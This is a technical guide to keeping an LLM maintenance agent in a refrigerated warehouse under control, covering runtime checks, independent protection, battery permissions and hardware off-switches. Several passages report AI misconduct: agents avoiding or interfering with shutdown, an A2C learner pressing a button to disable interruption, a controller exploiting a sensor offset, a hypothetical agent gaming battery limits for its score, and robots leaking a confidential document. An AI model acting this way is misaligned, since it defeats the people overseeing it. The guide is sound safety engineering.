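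### What a fixed range misses

The gateway that accepts only setpoints from 2 °C to 4 °C enforces a fixed range. It needs no sensor and no model of the building, and an engineer can test it in an afternoon. But it doesn't check the current temperature, so it can't distinguish a harmless defrost from a harmful one.

A rule such as "no defrost above 4.5 °C" would help, but a rule that checks only the current reading can still act too late. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish allowed states, where no limit has yet been violated, from the smaller set of safe states, where the controls can still prevent a violation.

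The cold store has such doomed states too. Suppose its compressor, once off, needs 15 minutes before it cools again. If the compressor is off and the air is at 4.8 °C, the food is within its limit, but nothing can stop the air from reaching 5.05 °C before cooling resumes. The highest safe temperature with the compressor off is therefore 4.75 °C. A compressor that restarted in three minutes would raise this to 4.95 °C, so the safe region depends on the equipment as well as on the limit.

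### A checking program with a simple backup

In runtime assurance, a program between a controller and its equipment blocks any command that would lead to an unsafe state. A common form is the Simplex design, which *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as a high-performance controller paired with a verified baseline controller that takes over when safety is threatened.

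The main controller can be anything, including a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a program on board predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The program needed no information about why the pilot had stopped flying, just as a checking program needs none about why an agent chose a command. The owner can therefore update the agent's language model without verifying the checking program again.

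At the warehouse, the backup could be the existing PLC program with its setpoint fixed at 3 °C. The program is short enough for an engineer to verify.

1. The agent proposes a command, such as a half-hour defrost.
2. The checking program reads the air temperature and simulates the command to its end, followed by full cooling under the backup.
3. If the simulated air stays below 5 °C throughout, the program passes the command on.
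4. If not, it puts the backup in charge.

If the air is at 4.4 °C, the defrost would warm it to 4.9 °C and the 15-minute restart would bring it to 5.15 °C, so the program blocks the defrost. The rule against defrosting when the air is above 4.5 °C would have allowed it.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes a simpler filter that predicts only the next state and checks whether it is safe. That is enough if someone has already worked out the whole safe region, which can be very hard for complicated equipment. Simulating the backup avoids that work, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise.

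The designer also has to decide when the agent gets control back. If the agent gets it back as soon as the state is safe again, control may switch back and forth every few minutes, which engineers call chatter, and this may wear out the compressor. The cold store's designer could prevent this by returning control only once the air has cooled to 3.5 °C, or once a technician has looked at the problem.

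Another method replaces the controller's command with the closest safe one, which might turn a half-hour defrost into a ten-minute one. Experts seem to disagree about its side effects. Hobbs and colleagues say it produces smooth changes and removes chatter. But in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) say such filters introduce chatter. A site should probably test this on its own equipment.

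A Simplex check lets the main controller act freely only where the backup is certain to recover, so a cautious estimate of that region restricts the controller more than necessary. Jäger and colleagues' Simplex design for mobile robots has several backups and calculates the safe region for the current situation as the robot moves. The robots stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, and the design also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by copying examples.

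Most such checks concern immediate physical dangers like collisions. The driving framework also checks whether a high-level command leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission within its remaining budget. LLM agents issue many high-level commands. For example, a warehouse robot sent to inspect a fan at the far end of the building might arrive safely but lack the charge to return.

### The barrier condition

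A checking program that steps in at the last possible moment has no room for error. Many designers therefore also limit how fast the equipment may approach its limit. Write h for the margin, meaning the distance between the present state and the limit. The barrier condition is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(state)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin that one step may use up.

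Suppose the warehouse adds a freezer room to its cold store. The room is at −20 °C and must not get warmer than −18 °C, so its margin is 2 °C. The program checks it every 15 minutes with γ = 0.25. The next margin must be at least 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 °C, so the next reading may be at most −19.5 °C. The program would block a defrost that brought the room to −19.4 °C, even though the food would still be 1.4 °C below its limit. The chilled room has the same 2 °C margin when its air is at 3 °C, so its next reading could be at most 3.5 °C.

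If each step were as large as allowed, the freezer's readings over the next hour would be −19.5, −19.13, −18.84 and −18.63 °C. The steps shrink as the temperature nears the limit, and it never quite gets there.

With γ = 1, the program allows anything that stays within the limit, and with γ = 0 it allows no loss of margin at all. How fast the margin can shrink also depends on the time between checks. If the program checked every minute and kept γ at 0.25, the room could use up almost 99% of its margin in 15 minutes.

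The program must also be able to meet the condition. Suppose the freezer warms by 1 °C an hour without cooling, or 0.25 °C per 15-minute step. Once the margin is below 1 °C, a 0.25 °C rise uses up more than a quarter of it and breaks the condition, so the compressor must already be cooling when the freezer reaches −19 °C. If the compressor takes 15 minutes to restart, the program has to start it at −19.25 °C.

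### Wrong models and wrong sensors

Now suppose someone props the freezer door open, and the room warms by 4 °C an hour instead of 1 °C. At −20 °C the program lets the agent switch the compressor off, because it predicts a reading of −19.75 °C after 15 minutes. The actual reading is −19 °C. The program then signals the compressor to start, but the room warms by another degree before the cooling begins. Half an hour after the program approved the command, the food is at its limit of −18 °C, even though the program worked as its designer intended.

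Hobbs and colleagues note that a safety guarantee becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model used to derive the guarantee. Planning for the worst plausible case can address this, but a program that always assumed an open door would never let the compressor stop at −20 °C, because one step could use up half the margin. A less restrictive remedy is to compare each prediction with the next reading. Here the prediction was wrong by 0.75 °C after a single step, which is enough to justify switching to the backup and calling a technician.

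A wrong sensor is worse because the comparison may not reveal the error. If the freezer's thermometer reads 2 °C too low, it shows −20 °C when the room is at its limit of −18 °C. The program calculates a margin of 2 °C and allows the reading to rise to −19.5 °C, which means a real temperature of −17.5 °C. The readings satisfy the barrier condition at every step while the room gets warmer than its limit.

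A learned controller can exploit a sensor error without anyone intending it to. In one trial in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, the thermometers inside the chillers read 2 °F higher than the main thermometer on the water supply. The 45 °F limit applied to the main thermometer, so the controller learned that it could set the chillers to 47 °F. The researchers present this as a useful discovery, which it was if the main thermometer was right, but if that thermometer was reading 2 °F low, the water was above its limit. Nobody can tell from the two readings alone which sensor was wrong.

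The prediction model, γ, the sensor calibration and the time between checks therefore need the same write protection as the limit. If the agent could change the freezer's assumed warming rate from 1 °C to 0.2 °C an hour, the limit would still be −18 °C, but the program would approve commands it used to refuse.

A check inside the controller can also share the controller's errors. In the building trials, the same neural-network system predicted energy use and whether an action would break a temperature limit. It retrained every day on the latest data, including data collected while it was controlling the building. An error in what it had learned could therefore make an action look both energy-efficient and safe. The building's own control system provided a separate check and could change a command before it reached the equipment.

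### Protection that shares nothing with the agent

Independent protection puts equipment into a safe state when it crosses a limit, and shares no sensors, software or write access with the normal controls. One example at the warehouse is a pressure switch wired into the compressor's motor circuit. If the refrigerant pressure gets too high, the switch opens the circuit and the compressor stops. Nobody can adjust the switch over the network. The electronics on each robot battery can also serve as independent protection, provided the agent cannot write to them.

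Turning equipment off can also cause harm. When a pressure switch stops a refrigeration compressor, it protects people from a burst pipe, but the food then warms up. To protect the food, the site needs a separate thermostat that starts the cooling and calls a technician. The pressure switch must override the thermostat when the two conflict.

The right response to a broken part also varies. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the F-16 system must not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, since a mistaken manoeuvre could do harm. A pressure switch, by contrast, should stop the compressor if a wire breaks.

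#### The value of independence

Suppose that once in ten years the agent sends a command that could burst a pipe, such as stopping the condenser fans, which carry heat away, while the compressor is running. The pressure switch fails once in every 100 demands. The expected number of unprotected events is

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year,

or one in 1,000 years.

Now suppose the installer saved money by replacing the switch with a pressure limit in the refrigeration controller's software. A factory reset could stop the fans and erase the limit at the same moment. If one unsafe event in ten also disables the protection, the sum has two parts:

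- Events that disable the protection: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year.
- Other events in which the protection happens to fail: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0009 a year.

The total rate of unprotected events is about 0.011 a year, or one in roughly 90 years. The shared controller makes such an event 11 times as likely.

Better components would hardly help, because the total would still be about 0.010 even if the protection failed only once in 1,000 demands. Reducing the shared failures from one event in 10 to one in 100 would lower the total to about 0.002. Separating the protection from the controls should therefore come before buying a better switch.

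The result also depends on how often the agent makes the mistake. An agent that sent one such command a month would cause about 0.12 unprotected events a year even with the fully separate switch, or about one every eight years. Someone should investigate the cause each time the protection acts.

#### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, and IEC 61511 is the version for process industries such as chemicals and gas. Both grade protection by safety integrity level (SIL). The table applies to protection that has to act no more than once a year.

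| Level | Average chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The warehouse's pressure switch fails once in 100 demands, which puts it on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. If the owner would accept a burst pipe only once in 10,000 years and expects one dangerous command every ten years, the protection must fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, which is at the strict end of SIL 2.

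A safety integrity level applies to the whole protective function: the sensor, the logic and the part that acts. A certified relay is not enough to reach that level if the sensor is in the wrong place, as the backup probes were at Taum Sauk. The standards also set requirements for design, testing and management, because component failure rates do not account for design mistakes. For protection that has to act more than once a year, the standards instead measure dangerous failures per hour.

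Regular tests help keep down the chance that a switch is dead when it is needed. Suppose a switch has a 2% chance each year of developing a fault that nobody can see. With a yearly test, a fault stays hidden for six months on average, so the chance that the switch is dead at any given moment is about 1%. With a test every five years, it is about 5%.

Under IEC 61511, a designer may not assume that an ordinary control system that does not meet the standard's requirements will fail dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. One unsafe command in ten years is therefore close to the lowest rate a designer could assume for conventional controls, and LLM agents have a much shorter record. Using an agent as the protection itself would be even harder to justify. To show with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 100 emergencies, the owner would need it to handle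 about 300 realistic emergencies without a failure. CISA also advises against using LLMs for safety decisions.

### Learned controllers in working plants

The best-documented examples of AI under such limits are learned controllers, and Google had an early one. From 2016, its system recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) also reports the disputed 40% saving from this arrangement. Operators found the recommendations laborious to carry out, so in 2018 Google let the system act directly.

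*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that read thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted the effects of possible actions and discarded those with low-confidence predictions. It checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen action against a second set of limits, and operators could return to the ordinary rules at any time. Gamble and Gao report that savings grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. They measured electricity per unit of cooling against past performance, which makes other explanations harder to rule out than a side-by-side test would. The conference paper *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes a learned controller that could regulate temperature and airflow on a server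 floor within a few hours.

The later trials in two commercial buildings had a stronger design, although the developers still ran the tests themselves. The learned controller and the ordinary one alternated daily for three months at each site, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand. Engineers had also tuned the ordinary controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat.

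Those trials had 59 limits on commands and 24 on results such as water temperatures. The controller could guarantee that it kept to the command limits. It could keep to the result limits only if its predictions were right, so it used ten neural networks and stayed further from a limit when their predictions disagreed. If it broke a limit by too much, the building's ordinary rules took over automatically, and a person had to flip a switch before the controller could resume.

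At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, controllers made by Yokogawa run the unit that uses a liquid called amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that Yokogawa trained and evaluated the controllers on a plant simulator, then connected them to the existing control system to use its safety functions. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, the plant's interlocks, which block dangerous combinations of actions, stayed fully intact.

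| Site | What the controller could change | What stayed fixed | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, 2018 | Cooling equipment settings | Operators' limits, checked again on site; ordinary rules as fallback | 12% at first, later about 30% |
| Two commercial buildings, 2022 | 12 settings, including water temperatures and the number of pumps | Ranges for each setting; the building system's checks; ordinary rules as fallback | 9% and 13% |
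| Fadhili gas plant | Settings in the acid gas unit, with no published list | Existing safety functions and interlocks | 10–15% of amine and steam, about 5% of power |

The companies involved reported all of these savings, and no outside body seems to have measured them. The Fadhili figures are the weakest because they are preliminary and Engineer Live gives neither a baseline nor a measurement period. Its article also says that the controllers can adapt to situations outside their training and that this makes them robust enough for critical uses. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* reports that Yokogawa claims they can adapt only "to a certain extent", and the interlocks are there for situations they cannot adapt to.

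Newer research points to similar savings, including the 14–21% that *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites. A survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), puts early savings from learned cooling control at a low double-digit percentage compared with manually configured systems. It also criticizes studies of prediction models for rarely measuring how much energy the predictions save.

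An agent doesn't seem to need wide access to save a lot of energy. The controller at the ENEOS chemical plant moves only two valves, yet its 40% cut in steam is the biggest saving any of these companies claim. The percentages aren't directly comparable, since the plants measured different things against different baselines. But a vendor who says an agent needs access to everything to save energy should have to explain why.

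### Lost savings and needless shutdowns

Tight limits also have drawbacks. Gamble and Gao write that Google deliberately kept its controller in a narrower range than necessary and accepted smaller savings. In the building trials, some limits contradicted each other, so the controller sometimes had no permitted action. The developers also found that some limits barred the learned controller from actions the ordinary controller was taking, and they worked with Trane to relax those limits.

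At many sites, the savings lost to tight limits are small compared with what the limits protect. Suppose the warehouse spends $60,000 a year on electricity for refrigeration, and the agent would save 13% with wide limits but 9% with tight ones. The tight limits cost $2,400 a year. If the cold store holds $240,000 of food, they pay for themselves by preventing one total loss in 100 years. These figures are invented, and tight limits might cost more than they save at a site with a huge power bill and cheap stock.

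The owner can also recover some of the savings without giving up protection. People can widen the fixed range and the checking program's limits as evidence accumulates, as Google said it planned to do. A quicker backup also enlarges the safe region, as with the compressor that restarts in three minutes. The pressure switch's setting should stay the same however well the agent performs, because it depends on what the pipes can withstand.

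Needless shutdowns are a serious problem because people switch off protection that annoys them. When the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system was being developed, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably be enough for pilots to turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They then set the system to act later than an alert pilot would.

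Equipment can often avoid false alarms by combining several sensors. Suppose pressure switches fail independently, and each one misses a real danger 2% of the time and trips falsely once in ten years.

| Arrangement | Misses a real danger | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 2% | One in 10 years |
| Either of two can stop the compressor | 0.04% | One in 5 years |
| Both of two must agree | 4% | Very rare |
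| Any two of three must agree | 0.12% | Very rare |

Requiring two switches to agree before a shutdown, as staff at Taum Sauk did with their probes, reduces false shutdowns but protects less well than a single switch. Requiring any two of three switches to agree improves on a single switch in both respects, though it takes two more switches. It does not help against a common-mode failure like the one in Merrimack Valley.

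## Dividing control of batteries and charging

Charging is part of the maintenance agent's everyday work, but it involves equipment that can catch fire and affects the agent's own power supply. A warehouse can still let the agent plan charging, because choosing which robot charges at two o'clock doesn't require access to the settings that stop a battery from overheating.

### How a lithium-ion battery charges

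A lithium-ion cell stores energy when a charger drives lithium ions from the positive electrode into the negative one, which is usually graphite. The charger works in two phases.

1. **Constant current.** The charger supplies a steady current, and the cell's voltage slowly rises.
2. **Constant voltage.** When the voltage reaches its limit, which is 4.2 volts for many cells, the charger holds it there. The current shrinks as the cell fills, and the charger stops once little current is flowing.

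If the charger kept charging a full cell, lithium metal could build up on the graphite and cause a short circuit inside the cell. The other materials would also start to break down and give off heat and gas. Charging a very cold cell can also deposit lithium metal, so a robot that has just left a freezer should warm up before it charges.

Once a cell is hot enough, often around 100 °C, reactions inside it start to produce heat. If they produce heat faster than the cell can lose it, the temperature rises and the reactions speed up. This process, called thermal runaway, can spread to neighbouring cells. Disconnecting the charger can prevent runaway but won't stop it once it has started, because the energy is already in the cell. The limits therefore have to act well before runaway begins.

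At the warehouse, the agent acts as a fleet scheduler, choosing which robot charges, when charging starts and how full the battery gets. The charger controls the current and the total voltage. The BMS measures each cell and signals to the charger how much current the battery can accept. It can also disconnect the battery regardless of the agent's commands.

The charger can't replace the BMS because it measures only the battery's total voltage. Suppose a battery has seven cells in series and the charger holds the total at 29.4 volts, an average of 4.2 volts per cell. If six cells have drifted to 4.15 volts, the seventh is at 29.4 − 6 × 4.15 = 4.5 volts and is overcharging, even though the total is correct.

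### What the agent may change

| The agent may set | The agent may propose | The agent must never write |
|---|---|---|
| The order in which robots charge | A return level below 20% | Cell voltage, current and temperature limits |
| When each robot charges | A target charge above 90% | BMS software |
| Target charge, from 50% to 90% | A larger power budget for the charging room | The chargers' software and maximum voltage |
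| An earlier return to the charger | Replacement of a weak battery | Fire detection, sprinklers, the server's backup battery and the switches that cut power |

The return level is the state of charge at which a robot stops work and goes to a charger. Proposals to change this level go to a technician through the same queue as changes to alarm thresholds.

An agent that maximises working hours could gain from almost everything in the right-hand column. A slightly higher voltage limit stores more energy in each charge, and a higher temperature limit ends interruptions on hot days. The gain would appear in that week's score, while the damage to the cells might take months to show.

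When BMS software needs an update, a technician can load the manufacturer's version onto one robot by cable and watch that robot for a few days before updating the others.

### How a lower return level strands half the fleet

Settings that pose no fire risk can still stop work in the warehouse. Suppose the owner replaces the robots with 40 smaller ones. Each has a 1.5 kWh battery and its own 1.5 kW charger, and draws an average of 0.3 kW while working. The charging room's power supply can run only 20 chargers at once.

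The robots leave their chargers at 90% and return at 20%. They all started the shift together, so they all return together. Twenty charge while the other 20 keep working until the chargers are free.

1. Charging from 20% to 90% takes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 kWh. At 1.5 kW, this takes 0.7 hours, or 42 minutes.
2. In 42 minutes, each waiting robot uses 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 kWh, or 14% of its battery.
3. The waiting robots therefore start charging at 20 − 14 = 6%.

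The fleet gets through with little to spare. Suppose the agent lowers the return level to 10% so the robots can work longer between charges.

| | Return at 20% | Return at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Working time after leaving the charger at 90% | 3 h 30 min | 4 h |
| Wait for the first 20 robots to charge | 42 min | 48 min |
| Charge each waiting robot needs | 14% | 16% |
| Result for the waiting robots | Start charging at 6% | Run out after 30 min |

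The change gains half an hour of work but strands half the fleet (20 robots) 18 minutes before a charger becomes free. If pushing each robot to a charger takes ten minutes, the two day-shift technicians need 100 minutes to recover them all.

The lowest return level that works is 15%, at which robots that have to wait reach a charger just as their batteries run out. An agent that tested a 10% level on two robots could easily miss this, because both would find free chargers and work longer, as predicted. Sending a change to a few robots first catches faults in individual robots, but it can miss a shortage of chargers that appears only when the whole fleet uses the same setting.

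The site doesn't need more chargers. Forty working robots use 12 kW on average, which eight chargers can supply. The agent could send half the robots to charge early, at 32%. They would be full after about 35 minutes. By then the others would be down to 20%, so the two groups would no longer need the chargers at the same time. The agent can do this within the permissions in the table.

The calculation assumes full charging power all the way to 90%, but the constant-voltage phase may begin earlier and slow the charge. If charging took an hour, the waiting robots would use all of their remaining 20%. The calculation also ignores energy lost in charging, the drive to the charger and differences between batteries. A worn battery that holds only 1.2 kWh would lose 17.5% during a 42-minute wait and arrive with 2.5%. The state of charge is also an estimate, and if it were six points too high, the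 robot would have no reserve. A real site should probably set the return level above 20%, or have waiting robots stop work.

### Fires in warehouses and battery plants

In February 2019, a fire destroyed the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Andover, England. Hundreds of robots there moved over the top of large storage grids, which people could not enter. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) gives the following sequence of events, based partly on the company's camera footage.

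| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:41 | Arcing, an electrical discharge across a gap, starts a fire as a robot charges |
| 02:15 | An engineer sees the fire, which the air-sampling detectors have missed |
| 02:26 | The sprinklers start while staff are trying to deal with the fire themselves |
| Later | Staff turn the sprinklers off for five minutes, turn them back on and call the fire service |

The emergency call came about an hour after the fire started. The fire grew significantly during the five minutes when the sprinklers were off, and the authority called the shut-off a significant factor in the system's failure to work as designed. The fire lasted four days, and Ocado put its cost at £100 million, according to the BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's follow-up *Presentation* (2019) concluded that firefighters could not have saved the building after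 the late call and the shut-off.

The BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* reports that a fault in a charging unit set fire to the plastic lid of a robot. A BMS that monitors only the cells might not have detected this, so a charging room also needs fire detection and a way to cut power to the chargers.

The authority's reports don't explain why staff turned off the sprinklers. An agent with access to the valves might do the same for a reason that looks sensible. If water was flowing but no smoke detector had gone off, it could conclude that a sprinkler pipe had burst and close the valve to protect the stock.

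EPRI (2024), a non-profit energy research organisation, worked with the battery-software company TWAICE and a US government laboratory to study failures at large battery plants that store electricity for the grid. EPRI's database contained 81 incidents, of which 26 had enough information to assign a cause. The researchers attributed only three of these directly to the cells or the modules that hold them. Most of the others began in the controls or in supporting equipment such as wiring and cooling.

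These figures may understate the number of faulty cells, because a fire can destroy the evidence of a manufacturing defect. TWAICE also sells battery-monitoring software, and the paper recommends such monitoring. Still, the results give an owner good reason to examine the controls and wiring as carefully as the cells.

Of the 30 incidents the database lists for 2018 and 2019, 27 happened in South Korea. The researchers classified seven of the Korean fires as failures of operation, meaning that the controls let the batteries run outside suitable limits. Many of the batteries had been above their recommended state of charge just before the fire, and a significant share of the fires happened above 90%. EPRI cautions that defective cells may also have contributed. The 90% figure comes from large stationary batteries and isn't a danger threshold for every battery, but it supports setting a fixed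 upper limit on the agent's charging range.

At the Elkhorn battery plant in Moss Landing, California, rainwater entered a battery container in September 2022 because workers had installed a vent shield badly. The water caused arcing and then thermal runaway. The controls had recorded alarms about failing electrical insulation two days earlier but had not passed them on properly to the operator. EPRI believes proper reporting could have stopped the fault from becoming a fire that consumed the whole unit. An agent that filters alarms to reduce interruptions could delay warnings in the same way.

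In 2021, a coolant leak at the Victorian Big Battery in Australia led to a fire that spread across two battery units. Engineers were still commissioning the plant, which means connecting and testing its equipment for the first time. EPRI notes that some fires at this stage grew because monitoring and communications were not yet working. A warehouse should therefore have its fire detection and BMS alarms running before it charges the first robot, even if it installs the agent later.

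No AI agent is known to have been at fault in any of these fires. Such fires have also become much rarer relative to the amount of storage in use. EPRI reports that the failure rate of grid batteries fell 97% between 2018 and 2023.

### Why an agent might keep itself powered

An agent without a survival instinct may still interfere with its own shutdown. Suppose a technician plans to switch off the agent's server at 2 a.m., when the agent will be halfway through a repair. If the agent pursues only the repair, it has a reason to postpone the shutdown, because it can't finish while it is off.

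#### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when a robot would leave its off switch alone. In the model, the robot has a plan whose value to a human is U, which may be negative. The robot can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which has a value of zero; or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the plan or switches the robot off.

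The robot tries to maximise value for the human but isn't sure how much its plan is worth to them. If it waits for the human to decide and the human always judges correctly, good plans go ahead and bad ones are stopped, so they are worth zero instead of a loss. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

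For example, the warehouse agent might plan to delay the evening's charging until electricity is cheaper. A good plan saves the owner $100, but a bad one loses the owner $200 because the robots run short of charge in the morning. The table shows the average value of each choice by the agent's own estimate.

| Chance that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for an owner who is always right | Wait for an owner who is wrong one time in ten |
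|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $10 | $70 | $57 |
| 99% | $97 | $99 | $89 |

At 70% confidence, the agent does better by waiting for the owner, even though the owner makes mistakes. At 99%, it does better by bypassing a fallible owner, because it expects to lose more from wrong refusals than it gains from correct ones. Bypassing the owner is a serious problem if the 99% estimate is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise found that an overconfident robot is hard to correct. But a robot that is too unsure of what people want is less useful, so a designer can't just add as much doubt as possible.

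The result depends on strong assumptions. The robot must be trying to do what is good for the human, and the human's decisions must be a reasonably reliable guide to what is good. The game also has only one decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn about U in another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

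*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model by having the human first communicate a preference, which the robot uses to estimate what the human wants. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If the human's reasoning is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants, and even then it may still disable it.

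An LLM agent may not fit the model in the off-switch game at all. Its owner can tell it to defer to people, but can't check that it is suitably uncertain about what they want, or that it acts on that uncertainty. The game gives developers a useful aim, but it can't assure a warehouse owner that a particular agent will accept being switched off.

#### Learning to avoid interruptions

A learned controller may come to avoid shutdowns through experience. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. These interruptions reduce the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, less than for sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though the owner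 only wanted to keep it dry.

The proposed solution is for the robot to learn as if nobody would interrupt it again. Whether this works depends on how the robot updates its estimates. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, values the next situation by the best action available there. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action actually taken. If the best action is worth 1 and a person forces a stop worth 0 half the time, Q-learning still uses 1, while Sarsa's average falls to 0.5. A small change to Sarsa solves the problem by using the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

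Orseau and Armstrong proved this for a world with a finite number of situations, all of which the robot can reach and keep exploring. The proof also assumes that the designers chose the right reward. It covers what the robot learns in the long run, so it doesn't guarantee good behaviour before then. It also doesn't resolve how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as an hour of maintenance every night, which the robot should prepare for but not try to avoid.

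*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two learning programs in a simple simulated warehouse. The route to the goal passed through a corridor where the robot had a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the run. A detour led to a button that disabled the interruption. One program, A2C, learned to press the button. The other, Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, ignored it, as the theory predicted, although the researchers had to slightly change how it recorded interrupted actions.

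These programs were far simpler than a modern LLM agent. Developers often train language models with methods closer to A2C than to Q-learning, and Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether all such methods can easily be made safe to interrupt. The Q-learning result may therefore not apply to a product that uses an LLM.

#### LLM-run robots with low batteries

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that controlled a small wheeled robot in an office. The researchers work at Andon Labs, which tests AI agents on practical jobs. The models chose high-level actions such as driving to a place, taking a photo or docking with the charger. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for people controlling the same robot remotely. Each model tried each task only five times, and newer models have since superseded the ones tested.

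The researchers also let the battery run low and made the charger appear broken to the models. A person then offered to fix the charger in return for a picture of a confidential document on an open laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, perhaps without recognising that the document was confidential. GPT-5 withheld the picture but revealed the laptop's location after the person offered to come and close it. Sharrock and colleagues describe individual conversations and don't compare them with the same requests to a fully charged robot, so the test reveals a security weakness but doesn't show that the low battery caused it.

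An earlier, unplanned incident is more relevant to maintenance. The charging dock failed while Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling the robot and the battery was at 19%. At first the model recommended that a person check the dock. But it kept receiving the same command to dock, and it filled pages with jokes, mock error messages and an announcement that the system had "chosen chaos". The researchers couldn't reproduce this with newer models. A warehouse could prevent such a loop, whatever the model does, by having ordinary software stop after three failed docking attempts and call a technician.

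In other experiments, some language models have interfered with a shutdown so they could finish a task, although results vary with the model and instructions.

### Cutting the power without the agent's help

A person should be able to switch off an agent's power without needing the agent's permission, its software or any equipment whose settings it can change. The owner then doesn't have to determine whether the agent would resist a shutdown.

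At the warehouse, the off switch has to sit between the backup battery and the agent's server, because the battery could keep the server running for four hours after the mains is turned off. The site may give the agent a minute's notice to finish a command, but a simple timer should then cut the power whether or not the agent has replied.

The chargers need a separate switch that both staff and the fire-detection system can operate. Cutting power to the chargers stops more energy from entering the batteries but doesn't remove the energy already stored, so the site still needs sprinklers and an early call to the fire service. Each robot also needs its own stop button, because it carries its own power.

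The refrigeration controller, the BMS, the fire detection and the log machine must stay on when the agent is switched off, so they should have power supplies that the agent's switch doesn't interrupt. The robots also need a fixed charging rule to fall back on, such as returning to charge at 30% battery and stopping work if no charger is free. Without one, staff might hesitate to switch off a misbehaving agent for fear of stranding the fleet. Regular shutdown drills can test whether the arrangement works.

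If the agent's model runs in a supplier's data centre, no switch in the warehouse can turn it off, so the site needs a switch that disconnects the agent from the gateway to its equipment. That switch must also block commands already queued, or the robots could keep receiving the agent's orders after someone disconnects it.

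## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

An owner who can cut the agent's power still has to decide which of its actions a person should check first. Checking every action can be risky, because a technician who gets hundreds of requests a day will probably stop reading them, and some dangers develop faster than a person can respond.

### Approving, supervising and setting limits

A site can require a person to approve an action before it takes effect, which engineers call having a human in the loop. The agent then does nothing if nobody answers. Alternatively, the agent can act while a person watches and can stop it, but the action goes ahead if that person looks away. People can also set limits in advance, such as the gateway's range of 2 °C to 4 °C, and leave the agent alone while it stays inside them. This gives them time to think through the limits and test them before the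 agent starts.

Magentic-UI, the Microsoft agent studied in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), combines all of these. It browses the web and runs code. Its user can edit the plan before work starts, take over the browser at any point, and approve or refuse irreversible actions.

Supervision depends heavily on whether the system counts silence as approval. In an experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people did eight web tasks alone and oversaw an agent on eight others. Letting the playback of the agent's work continue counted as approval, so a distracted person approved everything. According to the summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), oversight helped people avoid manipulative websites but also narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

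### A sorting rule and ten examples

A designer can choose between these arrangements by asking about each action, in this order, whether someone can undo it, how bad the worst result would be, how quickly harm would follow, and whether the action affects the agent itself.

1. Does it change anything that limits, measures, instructs or powers the agent? If so, the agent may only propose it, and a technician makes the change from a separate account.
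2. If everyone waited for an answer, would harm come before a person could respond? If so, a fixed automatic device has to prevent the harm, whatever the agent does.
3. Is the worst plausible result a small loss? If so, the agent may act within preset limits.
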